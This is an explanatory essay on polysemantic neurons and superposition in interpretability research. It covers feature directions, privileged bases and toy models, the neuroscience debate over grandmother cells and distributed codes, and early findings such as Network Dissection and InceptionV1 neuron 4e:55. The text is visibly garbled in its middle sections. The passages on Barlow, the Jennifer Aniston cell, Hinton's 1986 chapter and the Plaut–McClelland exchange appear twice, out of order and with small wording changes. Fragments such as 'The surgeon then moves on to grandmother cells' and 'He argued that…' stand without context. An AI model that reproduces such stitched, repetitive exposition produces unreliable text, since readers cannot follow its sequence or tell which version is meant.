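# How polysemanticity and superposition came to be seen as the central obstacle to interpreting neural networks

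## Neurons, features and directions

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input a trained neural network represents and how the network uses them to produce an output. The obvious place to start is the neuron, a unit that produces one number for each input. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can't explain a network one neuron at a time if they can't say what these neurons stand for. One explanation for polysemanticity, called superposition, is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. By 2022, much of the field had based its goals on this explanation.

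### Layers and directions

A network processes an input in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights, and no engineer decides what any neuron will respond to.

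A layer of two neurons gives two numbers for each input, say (3, 1), which are the coordinates of a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. A layer of 1,000 neurons gives a point in a space with 1,000 axes, called the layer's activation space. Nobody can picture such a space, but lengths and angles work there as they do in two dimensions.

A direction is an arrow in that space. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define it in *Zoom In* as a linear combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of neuron 1 plus 0.8 of neuron 2. A single neuron is the special case where the combination contains only that neuron and the arrow runs along an axis. The dot product measures how far a point lies along a direction of length 1. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, so for the point (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) it is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Two directions at right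 angles have a dot product of zero, and any other value means that they overlap. For two directions of length 1, the value is always between −1 and 1.

### The hope of one neuron for each feature

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog snout. A researcher could label each neuron in such a network and use the labels to interpret the weights. For example, a large positive weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron would mean that wheels count as evidence for a car. Olah and colleagues found such a car neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It takes input from window features at the top of its field of view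 and wheel features at the bottom.

Neuron 4e:55 of the same network responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no property common to all of them.

Polysemanticity compounds across connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

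In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and intervening on those activations changes the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts. Deciding whether the concepts are unrelated is harder and, for now, a matter of judgement. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of neurons in language models, distinguishes polysemantic neurons from faceted ones, which fire for related things. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons is faceted, since all three are cutlery, whereas one that fires for dice and poetry is polysemantic.

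"Feature" is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes those that only the network has discovered, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and called this definition slightly circular. It also assumes that a large enough network would dedicate neurons to individual features, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

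Most work in the field then assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the feature's strength is a single number that scales the arrow. This is the linear representation hypothesis. When several features are present their arrows add up:

activations = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is a feature's direction and each f its strength on the current input. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words: start at "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". There is also an argument from how networks compute. Every neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the layer before it, which is a dot product, so it can pick up a feature that lies along a direction in one step. A feature in some more tangled form would take extra layers to unpack. Barez and colleagues find good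 support for the modest version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, and substantial evidence against the version on which all of them do.

### When the axes matter

Even if features are directions, there is no reason to expect them to lie along the neuron axes in a word embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that every word's embedding can be multiplied by any invertible matrix M if the inverse, M⁻¹, is built into the weights that take the embeddings as input. The two matrices cancel, so the network computes exactly what it did before, but the coordinates now hold different values. What a single coordinate represents therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of basis.

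In a layer with a ReLU on each neuron, the result depends on where the axes lie. For example, the ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Brown, Vyas and Bansal point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that a linear network can always undo a rotation of the activations in a later layer, but a nonlinear network generally cannot.

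Axes that the architecture makes special in this way form a privileged basis. This encourages features to align with those axes during training, because each neuron applies its function separately. Features on separate neurons can vary without affecting each other, while two features on one neuron pass through the function together and can interfere.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether neurons owe their special position to the activation function. He trained small networks to compress and rebuild simple images, using activation functions that act along unusual axes instead of the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered around the unusual axes and showed no preference for the neurons. This is good evidence that the activation function is the cause, at least in small networks. It doesn't show that each axis has a single meaning, since activations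 that cluster around the same axis can stand for different things.

Many researchers therefore reserve the word "neuron" for units that come directly after such a function. An awkward case for this rule is the residual stream in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The stream is a running total that carries information between layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Its coordinates should have no special meaning, by the argument about M and M⁻¹. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a trained transformer in which a few dozen coordinates took extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. They also trained transformers with the stream rotated away from the axes of the computation, and these performed just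 as well, so the preference for certain coordinates looks like a side effect of training that the network does not need.

### Polysemantic neurons with and without superposition

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee it. The alignment can fail in two quite different ways.

A layer of two neurons whose activations may be negative can represent two unrelated features, A and B, along directions at right angles to each other but 45 degrees off the neuron axes. A points along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71). When A alone is present at strength 1, both neurons activate at 0.71. When B alone is present at strength 1, the first neuron activates at −0.71 and the second at 0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, so anyone who inspects them one at a time will call both polysemantic.

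Yet the layer has lost no information. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the activations are (1.41, 2.83). Their dot product with A's direction is 3 and with B's direction is 1, which are the original strengths. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns each feature with its own axis. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas the dot products between feature directions stay the same under any rotation of the axes.

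The same two neurons can also represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: A along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a dot product of −1/2. No rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are only two axes. Rotation also preserves dot products, so it can't put even two of these features on separate axes, which would require a dot product of zero.

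The overlap has a price. When one feature is active, the readouts of the others pick up a false signal, which researchers call interference. Here is what happens when a later layer reads each feature by its dot product and then applies a ReLU:

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activations | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
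| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is perfect. With two present, each appears at half its true strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, and no method of reading could distinguish the input from an empty one. The arrangement is useful only if the features are sparse, that is, if each is absent from most inputs and they rarely occur together. In 2022, small networks trained on artificial sparse features learned the same triangular arrangement.

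This second case is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Counting directions is not enough to establish superposition, because any number of them can be drawn in a plane. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) therefore requires both that the directions overlap and that some decoder can recover every feature to within a stated error. The two features at 45 degrees fail the overlap condition, while the three at 120 degrees meet both conditions if they are sparse enough. As Shi and colleagues note, two directions in a plane that are not perpendicular could also meet both conditions, even though the plane has enough dimensions for two features. The dispute about trained networks is over the stronger claim that features outnumber dimensions.

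Superposition in a layer of neurons implies polysemantic neurons. Every feature must affect at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. Those features could be related, but in a large and varied set it is unlikely that they always would be. Superposition can occur even when each feature lies along a single neuron's axis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together they represent 200 features, and later layers can use the context to determine which meaning applies.

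Neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition, as every neuron is in the example of the pair at 45 degrees. A researcher can show that a neuron is polysemantic by studying it alone, but to show superposition they must find more features than the layer has neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for neurons like 4e:55. One is superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and have to share them. Another is incidental polysemanticity, in which the accidents of initialization and training can lead features to share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Other researchers question whether the features have been identified correctly. A neuron that looks polysemantic may respond to a single property that people have no word for, or the network may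 not represent its features as single directions. All of these explanations have some roots in an older debate in neuroscience about whether the brain represents each thing with one cell or with a pattern across many.

The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The name stuck, mostly as a label for a view that few people wanted to hold.

In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed a more careful version, which he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He argued that higher sensory areas represent their input with as few active neurons as possible, and that each of these neurons stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Perceiving a scene would therefore take several active neurons, much as describing it takes several words.

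The most famous evidence came in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues published recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for the other celebrities the patient saw. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry and for her written name. A photograph and a name have no shapes or colours in common, so this cell seemed to respond to the person.

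### The case for patterns

Geoffrey Hinton had simulated a network with distributed codes by 1981. The standard defence of such codes is the chapter "Distributed Representations" by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986). They granted that local codes are easy to understand and build, and that they help the theorist know what the parts of a network stand for. But they warned that this understanding can be an illusion if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting units.

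In a network that recognises words, the unit for "blur" also responds weakly to "blue", because the words share letters. He argued that what matters is whether the cell codes for more than one thing.

Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), replied that the recordings don't show that any neuron responds to only one thing. One study had found a single neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Nobody knew how it would have responded to a 28th, or whether it was responding to the whole face or to some detail that other faces share. Researchers would have to test a neuron on everything to establish that it responds to only one thing, but they can estimate from a sample how selective it is.

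Quian Quiroga and colleagues had made such an estimate in 2008 for the region that contains the Jennifer Aniston cell. They concluded that each familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 neurons there, or roughly two million cells, and that each cell may respond to between 50 and 150 things. Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the analysis behind the estimate had found that a cell responds to at least 0.2% of distinct things. If a cell responded to only one thing, that thing would make up at least 0.2% of everything the person could recognise, so the person could recognise at most 500 things. This seems to me the strongest point in the exchange, although the estimate extrapolates from a small set of pictures and covers only one region of the brain.

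## One cell for each thing, or a pattern over many: the older debate

Neuroscientists were arguing about what a single cell stands for decades before anyone looked inside an image classifier. In a local code, each thing the brain represents has its own cell or set of duplicate cells. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many cells, and each cell takes part in many patterns. In the 1980s, psychologists who modelled the mind with small neural networks had the same argument about their models. Interpretability researchers later adopted terms from this debate and repeated some of its confusions.

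### Hand cells and grandmother cells

In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington wondered whether signals from the senses might converge on "pontifical" nerve cells, but he rejected the idea in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells (Quian Quiroga, 2013). In 1967, however, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted "gnostic" neurons, each of which would respond to one complex thing such as a face, a hand or an expression. Two years later Charles Gross and colleagues found a neuron in a macaque's temporal cortex that responded selectively to images of hands. Gross later admitted that he had been nervous about calling it a hand cell.

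Such cells are usually called grandmother cells, after a joke that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT in about 1969. In the joke, a brain surgeon cures Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, by removing every cell that responds to his mother. In Zimmer's (2009) retelling, Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he used to eat but stares blankly when asked who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The name stuck, but mostly as a label for a view that few people wanted to hold.

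Horace Barlow put forward a more careful version in 1972, which he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He proposed that the higher sensory areas represent their input with as few active neurons as possible, and that each neuron stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. In his account, perceiving a scene takes several active cells, much as describing it takes several words.

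The most famous evidence came in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues published recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for photographs of the other celebrities the patient saw. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry and for her written name. A photograph and a name have no shapes or colours in common, so this cell seemed to respond to the person.

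### The case for patterns

Geoffrey Hinton had simulated a network with distributed codes by 1981. The standard defence of such codes is *Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986). They granted that a local code is easy to understand and build, and that it helps the theorist to know what the parts of a network stand for. But they warned that this understanding can be an illusion if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting units.

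Their most surprising argument is about accuracy. Suppose a group of units, each either on or off, has to represent the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. With a local code, 400 units divide the square into a 20-by-20 grid of zones, and exactly one unit is on for each position. As the dot moves straight across the square, the code takes 20 different values.

If each of the 400 units instead has a circular zone of radius 0.1, with the centres scattered at random, the zones overlap and a typical dot turns on about 13 units. A line across the square passes through every zone whose centre lies within 0.1 of it, which is about 80 zones. The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, so it takes about 160 values along the line instead of 20. Doubling the radius doubles this number. The combination of active units now locates the dot much more precisely, even though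 each unit alone locates it less precisely.

Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. For a feature with k continuous properties, such as position, orientation and size, they derive

accuracy ∝ n·rᵏ⁻¹

where n is the number of units and r the radius of their zones. With six properties, doubling the radius therefore improves accuracy by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. A local code's accuracy grows only with the k-th root of n.

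Coarse coding works only when features are sparse, because if several dots lie inside the same zones, the active units no longer show where each dot is. The chapter's rule of thumb is that zones should be about as wide as the gaps between features present at the same time. Nearby features also turn on nearly the same units, so they tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network. That is fine for positions in space, where neighbouring dots usually call for similar responses, but less so for unrelated things that happen to have similar codes.

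Hinton and colleagues extended the argument to arbitrary pairings, where a local code looks most natural. Knowing what "cat" means doesn't help anyone guess what "cot" means, so a separate unit for each word seems the obvious way to connect spellings to meanings. They instead considered intermediate units that each respond to a whole set of words and support every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. The network accepts an element only if all the active units support it. A wrong element gets through if every active unit happens to cover some other word with that element, and the probability of this is

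[1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ

where u is the number of units that each word activates, w the number of words that each unit covers, and p the fraction of words whose meaning contains the element. Take u = 100, w = 200 and p = 0.01. There are then twice as many words as units, yet the probability of a false element is about 5 in 10 million. At four words for each unit (w = 400), it jumps to 16%. If the elements are ten times as common, errors are practically certain even at w = 200. So the 1986 chapter already contained a worked example of a network with more items than units, and it depended on sparsity.

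Distributed codes also generalize. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of these units are also active for gorillas, so the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, training corrects the connections from the units that all apes share, and the network predicts that only chimpanzees like onions. In a local code, a change to the chimpanzee unit doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalizing. Sharing units does harm when the items are unrelated, which Hinton and colleagues call interference.

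The last argument comes from damaging a network. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 20 intermediate units to match 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing one intermediate unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words rather than the loss of a single word. Of 140 errors in 10,000 tests, 83 produced exactly the meaning of some other word. Hinton and colleagues compare these errors to those of patients with a form of dyslexia who see "peach" and say "apricot". In another test, they added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they then retrained the network on most of the words, it also improved on the words they had left out.

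This network had as many intermediate units as words, enough for one unit per word, yet each unit took part in representing many words. Evidently, units can come to be shared even when there is no shortage of them.

### What the recordings showed

By the 2000s most neuroscientists and psychologists accepted some form of distributed code. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) that they had given up on single cells too soon. Over decades of recordings, researchers had found cells with very selective responses, and Bowers took these as evidence that local codes are biologically plausible. He argued that a cell can respond to several things and still be part of a local code, as long as it codes for only one of them. In a network that recognises words, for example, the unit for "blur" also responds weakly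 to "blue" because the words share letters.

Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), replied that the recordings don't show this. One study had found a single neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Nobody knew how it would have responded to a 28th, or whether it was responding to the whole face or to some detail that other faces share. Researchers can't establish that a cell responds to only one thing without testing it on everything, but they can estimate from a sample how selective it is.

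Quian Quiroga and colleagues had made such an estimate in 2008 for the medial temporal lobe, the region of the Jennifer Aniston cell. They concluded that each familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 neurons there, or roughly two million cells, and that each cell may respond to between 50 and 150 different things. Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the analysis behind the estimate had found that a cell responds to at least 0.2% of distinct things. If a cell responded to only one thing, that thing would have to be at least 0.2% of everything the person could recognise, so the person could recognise at most 500 things. This is the strongest point in the exchange, although the estimate extrapolates from a small set of pictures and covers only one region of the brain.

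Plaut and McClelland also pressed Bowers on what counts as one thing. A grandmother is an easy case, but they imagined a harder one, a slice of toast that Bowers had for breakfast on 28 February 2009. He met that slice only once and still recognised it as toast. A cell for toast in general would explain this, but it wouldn't distinguish buttered toast from burnt toast. Wherever the theorist stops adding cells, some distinction that matters in some context will be missing. And if each remembered slice has its own cell and a new slice activates many of them, the code is distributed. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers insists that the theory has only ever been about familiar things. That answers the objection about the single slice, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide familiar kinds. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty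 when they try to define a feature.

In their reply, Plaut and McClelland also distinguished two properties that people often confuse. Sparsity is the fraction of cells that are active for a given thing. "Perplexity" is the degree to which the things that activate a given cell are unrelated, and they called a cell "multiplex" if those things seem unrelated. A code can be both sparse and multiplex. In the rodent hippocampus, for example, few cells are active at any moment, but the same cell can fire in completely different places in two very similar enclosures.

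A multiplex cell is very nearly what interpretability researchers now call a polysemantic neuron. Such cells didn't worry Plaut and McClelland. They wanted their models to capture which things are similar to which, and it mattered little to them whether anyone could say what an individual unit represented, though it has to matter to someone trying to interpret a trained network.

### When patterns blend

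Distributed codes can become ambiguous when they represent several items at once. Suppose that four units represent four items: A turns on units 1 and 2, B turns on 3 and 4, C turns on 1 and 3, and D turns on 2 and 4. Any one item is easy to identify. But A and B together turn on all four units, and so do C and D, so it's impossible to tell from the units which pair is present. This problem, which Christoph von der Malsburg described in 1986, is known as the superposition catastrophe, and it can't happen when each item has its own unit.

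"Superposition" here means that several patterns are active at once, not that features outnumber dimensions. The two meanings are related because patterns can be confused in this way only if they overlap. The catastrophe is an extreme case of interference, like the three features at 120 degrees that cancel out when all are present.

Short-term memory has to keep several things active at once, so Bowers and colleagues suspected it might push a network towards local codes. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they trained a recurrent network, which carries activity forward from step to step, to hold several words at once over the same units. It developed units for single letters and single words, and developed more of them when it had to hold more words at once.

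A follow-up by Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, challenged the argument that only distributed codes generalize. Two versions of a network with 200 hidden units (the units between input and output) were trained to repeat lists of up to nine short words. One version trained on 30 of 1,000 possible words and the other on 300. Both could repeat lists of familiar words. With new words, the version trained on 30 failed almost completely, while the version trained on 300, the one that had learned local codes, did very well.

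Martin's doctoral thesis from the same university, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), did not confirm the 2014 result. Raising the risk of a superposition catastrophe did not lead to more highly selective units, so it remains unclear whether the need to keep several things active favours local codes in general. Martin also found that when a unit was removed, the class of input that suffered most was rarely the one for which the unit was most selective. This suggests that labelling a neuron by what excites it most can be misleading.

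### Two meanings of "distributed"

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the word "distributed" covers two different strategies, which he calls composition and superposition, although much of the debate places codes on a single scale from less to more distributed. His example comes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 compared ways of using on-off units to represent 16 stimuli, made up of four shapes in each of four colours.

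| Code | Units needed | Units on for a green square | What a single unit in the next layer can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for each coloured shape | 16 | 1 | Any set of the 16 stimuli |
| One unit for each colour and one for each shape | 8 | 2 | Any colour, any shape, any one coloured shape, but not every set |
| An arbitrary pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | Between 0 and 4 | Any one coloured shape, but few whole colours or shapes |

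The code with eight units uses composition. It represents colour and shape separately and combines them, so a green square is a pattern over two units. Each unit still has a single clear meaning, and a network that has learned something about green things can apply it to a green shape it was not trained on. The code with four units uses superposition. Each unit is on for eight of the 16 coloured shapes, and those eight need not have anything in common.

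People often say that distributed codes generalize and that they can represent more things than there are units. Olah points out that the generalization comes from composition and the extra capacity from superposition. The arguments of 1986 include an example of each. The apes illustrate composition, because they share units that stand for something apes have in common. The words illustrate superposition, because they share units as a result of there being more words than units.

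A code with separate units for colors and shapes doesn't specify which color goes with which shape. A red circle and a blue square turn on the units for red, blue, circle and square, and so do a red square and a blue circle. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the older literature on this problem may help to explain recent findings in interpretability. Language models may, for instance, use some vectors only to link one piece of information to another. Such a vector would look like a feature but wouldn't correspond to any property of the input.

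### Cells tuned to combinations

The eight-unit code also limits what later layers can do. Suppose a unit in the next layer should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. It adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights for black and circle must add up to more than the threshold, and so must those for white and triangle, so the four weights together must exceed twice the threshold. But the weights for black and triangle must add up to no more than the threshold, and so must those for white and circle, so the same four weights must also total no more than twice the threshold, which is impossible.

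One extra unit that responds only to black circles solves the problem. If c is 1 for black and 0 for white, and s is 1 for a circle and 0 for a triangle, the extra unit supplies the product cs, and the sum 1 − c − s + 2cs is 1 for the two wanted stimuli and 0 for the others. There are 16 ways to sort the four stimuli into "fire" and "don't fire". A single unit can do 14 of them from colour and shape alone, and all 16 with the extra unit as a further input. Hinton and colleagues gave a similar example, in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. No single letter distinguishes the words from the non-words, but units for the pairs "wi" and "le" do.

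Neuroscientists say that a cell has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several task variables. The useful kind is nonlinear, like the product above, because the next layer could compute a simple sum of colour and shape itself. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and then either recognise or reproduce the sequence. Many cells responded to combinations of picture, position and type of test. These responses spread the population's activity over many dimensions, which lets a linear readout make many distinctions. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes.

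A cell of this kind is as hard to label as one in superposition, but for nearly the opposite reason. Nonlinear mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over many dimensions so that later cells can use their combinations, while superposition squeezes many features into few dimensions to save room. An experimenter who finds a neuron that responds to several things can't tell from that neuron alone which of the two is the cause.

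### How often features occur together

Interpretability researchers kept much of the older framework. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, part of a course on interpretability, Bau (2024) presents the hope of one neuron for each concept as the "local representation" hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that superposition is closely related to the distributed and population codes of neuroscience. They and Olah shifted the focus to how often features occur together.

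The number of features a group of units can represent depends on whether the features can occur together. Ten on-off units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, ten features use all 1,024, so there is room for only one feature per unit. If only one feature is ever present at a time, the same ten units can represent 1,024 features. Patterns used for combinations of features (composition) are therefore unavailable for representing additional features (superposition).

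Most real features fall somewhere in between. A hundred features that can occur in any combination need 100 units. If no more than two are ever present at once, there are only 5,051 combinations, and 13 units have enough patterns for all of them. With up to three at once, it takes 18. These are minimums, and a decoder might need a complicated nonlinear rule to recover the features. Even so, when few features are present at once, a network could let them combine, as in the eight-unit code, and still represent more features than it has units.

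Hinton and colleagues had already seen that coarse coding needs sparse features, and Olah does not claim novelty. Their work differs partly in purpose, since the earlier researchers asked which code would serve a brain or a model well, while Olah wants to take a trained network apart. If a network composes independent features, a researcher can study a hundred features instead of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. But if those features also overlap, the researcher must first find their directions, because they no longer line up with individual neurons. Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996, offered one way to look for them.

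## Neurons that respond to unrelated things: first reports and readings, 2013 to 2021

In the 2010s, researchers began to ask what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to, as neuroscientists had long asked about cells in the brain. They could show a network as many pictures as they liked and record every neuron. They usually collected the pictures that activated a neuron most, called its top images, and looked for something these pictures shared. Image networks apply each neuron at every position in the picture. Researchers call these copies together a unit, a filter or a channel, and treat them as one neuron.

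### Random directions that look meaningful

This method assumes that the neuron is the right unit to study. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by also ranking images along random directions, using the dot product of each image's activations with a random vector. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the top photographs for both neurons and random directions also seemed to share features. They concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units" that holds the meaning in the higher layers.

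They judged the images by eye and reported no counts. Some of their descriptions also seem stretched to fit the images, such as that of a neuron responding to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one. To support their claim, they pointed out that word embeddings carry meaning in directions unrelated to the axes. But AlexNet's ReLUs give it a privileged basis, which an embedding lacks, so its neurons might well matter more than random directions.

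### Several facets of one thing

The images that most activate a neuron can look varied because the thing it detects looks varied. The output neuron for "grocery store", for example, has to respond to rows of fruit, to a cashier at work and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, wanted to see each of these facets separately. The standard technique, activation maximization, starts from a random image and repeatedly changes its pixels to increase the neuron's activation. If the neuron has many facets, the result tends to be a jumble of fragments.

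Nguyen and colleagues therefore sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters, based on the activations each image produced in a late layer. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started the optimisation from that blurred average. For the bell pepper neuron, this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. Nguyen and colleagues compared such neurons to the Halle Berry cell in the human brain.

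This reading suits output neurons, since training assigns each of them a single class, but it was less convincing for neurons in the two layers before the output. One of these seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top 15 images also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might detect "something underwater". They also considered that their clusters might have mixed different things, or that such neurons might be true amalgams that help to classify many kinds of image. Two other visualisation methods did not settle the question. The optimised images could also mislead. For some neurons, the procedure produced the same yellow dog from starting pictures as different as a photocopier and a truck. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites the supplement to this work among the early reports of polysemantic neurons.

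### Rotating the axes

Whether neurons are more meaningful than random directions is a question that calls for numbers. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, provided them with the help of a large image collection in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, many of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then compared these regions with the labelled regions for every concept:

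IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

"Network Dissection" counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) score exceeded 0.04, which is a loose match. Still, when people checked the labels for a late layer of AlexNet, they found 71% descriptive, compared with 91% for labels written by humans.

Bau and colleagues tested whether individual neurons are special by applying a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. If most directions are meaningful, rotating the axes should change which concepts have detectors but not how many, whereas if the neurons are special, the number should fall. Each new axis is a blend of all 256 neurons, with a typical weight of about 1/16. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it exactly. The number of different concepts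 with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant loss in both networks tested.

This is the best evidence from the period that neuron axes are more meaningful than random directions, at least in image classifiers. Bau and colleagues took it as a sign that networks partly separate concepts without being trained to. But they compared neurons only with random directions, so other directions could be even more meaningful. They also kept only the best label for each neuron, even when several concepts passed the threshold, so they could not count polysemantic neurons. In one layer of GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), they found a neuron that responded to horses and dogs and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. They described both as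 generalizations.

Two other results from Bau and colleagues bear on why neurons might respond to unrelated things. Batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of concept detectors, and they suspected this was because it makes the axes of the representation easier to rotate during training. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons produced many more detected concepts at almost the same accuracy, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 didn't add significantly more. They couldn't tell whether the network had reached a limit on how well it could separate concepts or whether more concepts wouldn't have helped with its task. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) took the same view of neurons and reported many interpretable ones in state-of-the-art models.

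### Cats, foxes and cars

Neuron 4e:55 came to light through a simpler way of showing facets. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, optimised several images for the same neuron at once and added a "diversity term" that penalises them for being alike. To compare two images, they first computed for each one how strongly every pair of neurons i and j in a layer is active at the same positions:

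Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ·aⱼ, summed over all positions in the image

They treated the resulting table as one vector and scaled it to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors measures the similarity of the two images. The diversity term is minus the sum of these similarities over all pairs, and the optimisation maximises it together with the neuron's activation.

For many neurons, the diverse images showed different aspects of one thing. A neuron that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and even to a spoon of similar texture and colour. Another responded to many kinds of ball. The images for neuron 4e:55, however, showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, which have no obvious property in common. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded from such cases that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

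The diversity term rewards any difference, so it can also introduce things unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes. *Feature Visualization* therefore recommends checking the results against real images. The notes on the rest of the network in *Feature Visualization — Appendix* suggest that 4e:55 was not the only such neuron. Neurons that react to several unrelated concepts begin to appear in layer 4d. In 4e, the concepts that share a neuron usually still look alike, such as satellite dishes and sombreros. By layer 5b, the neurons no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. These notes are impressions from browsing and include no counts.

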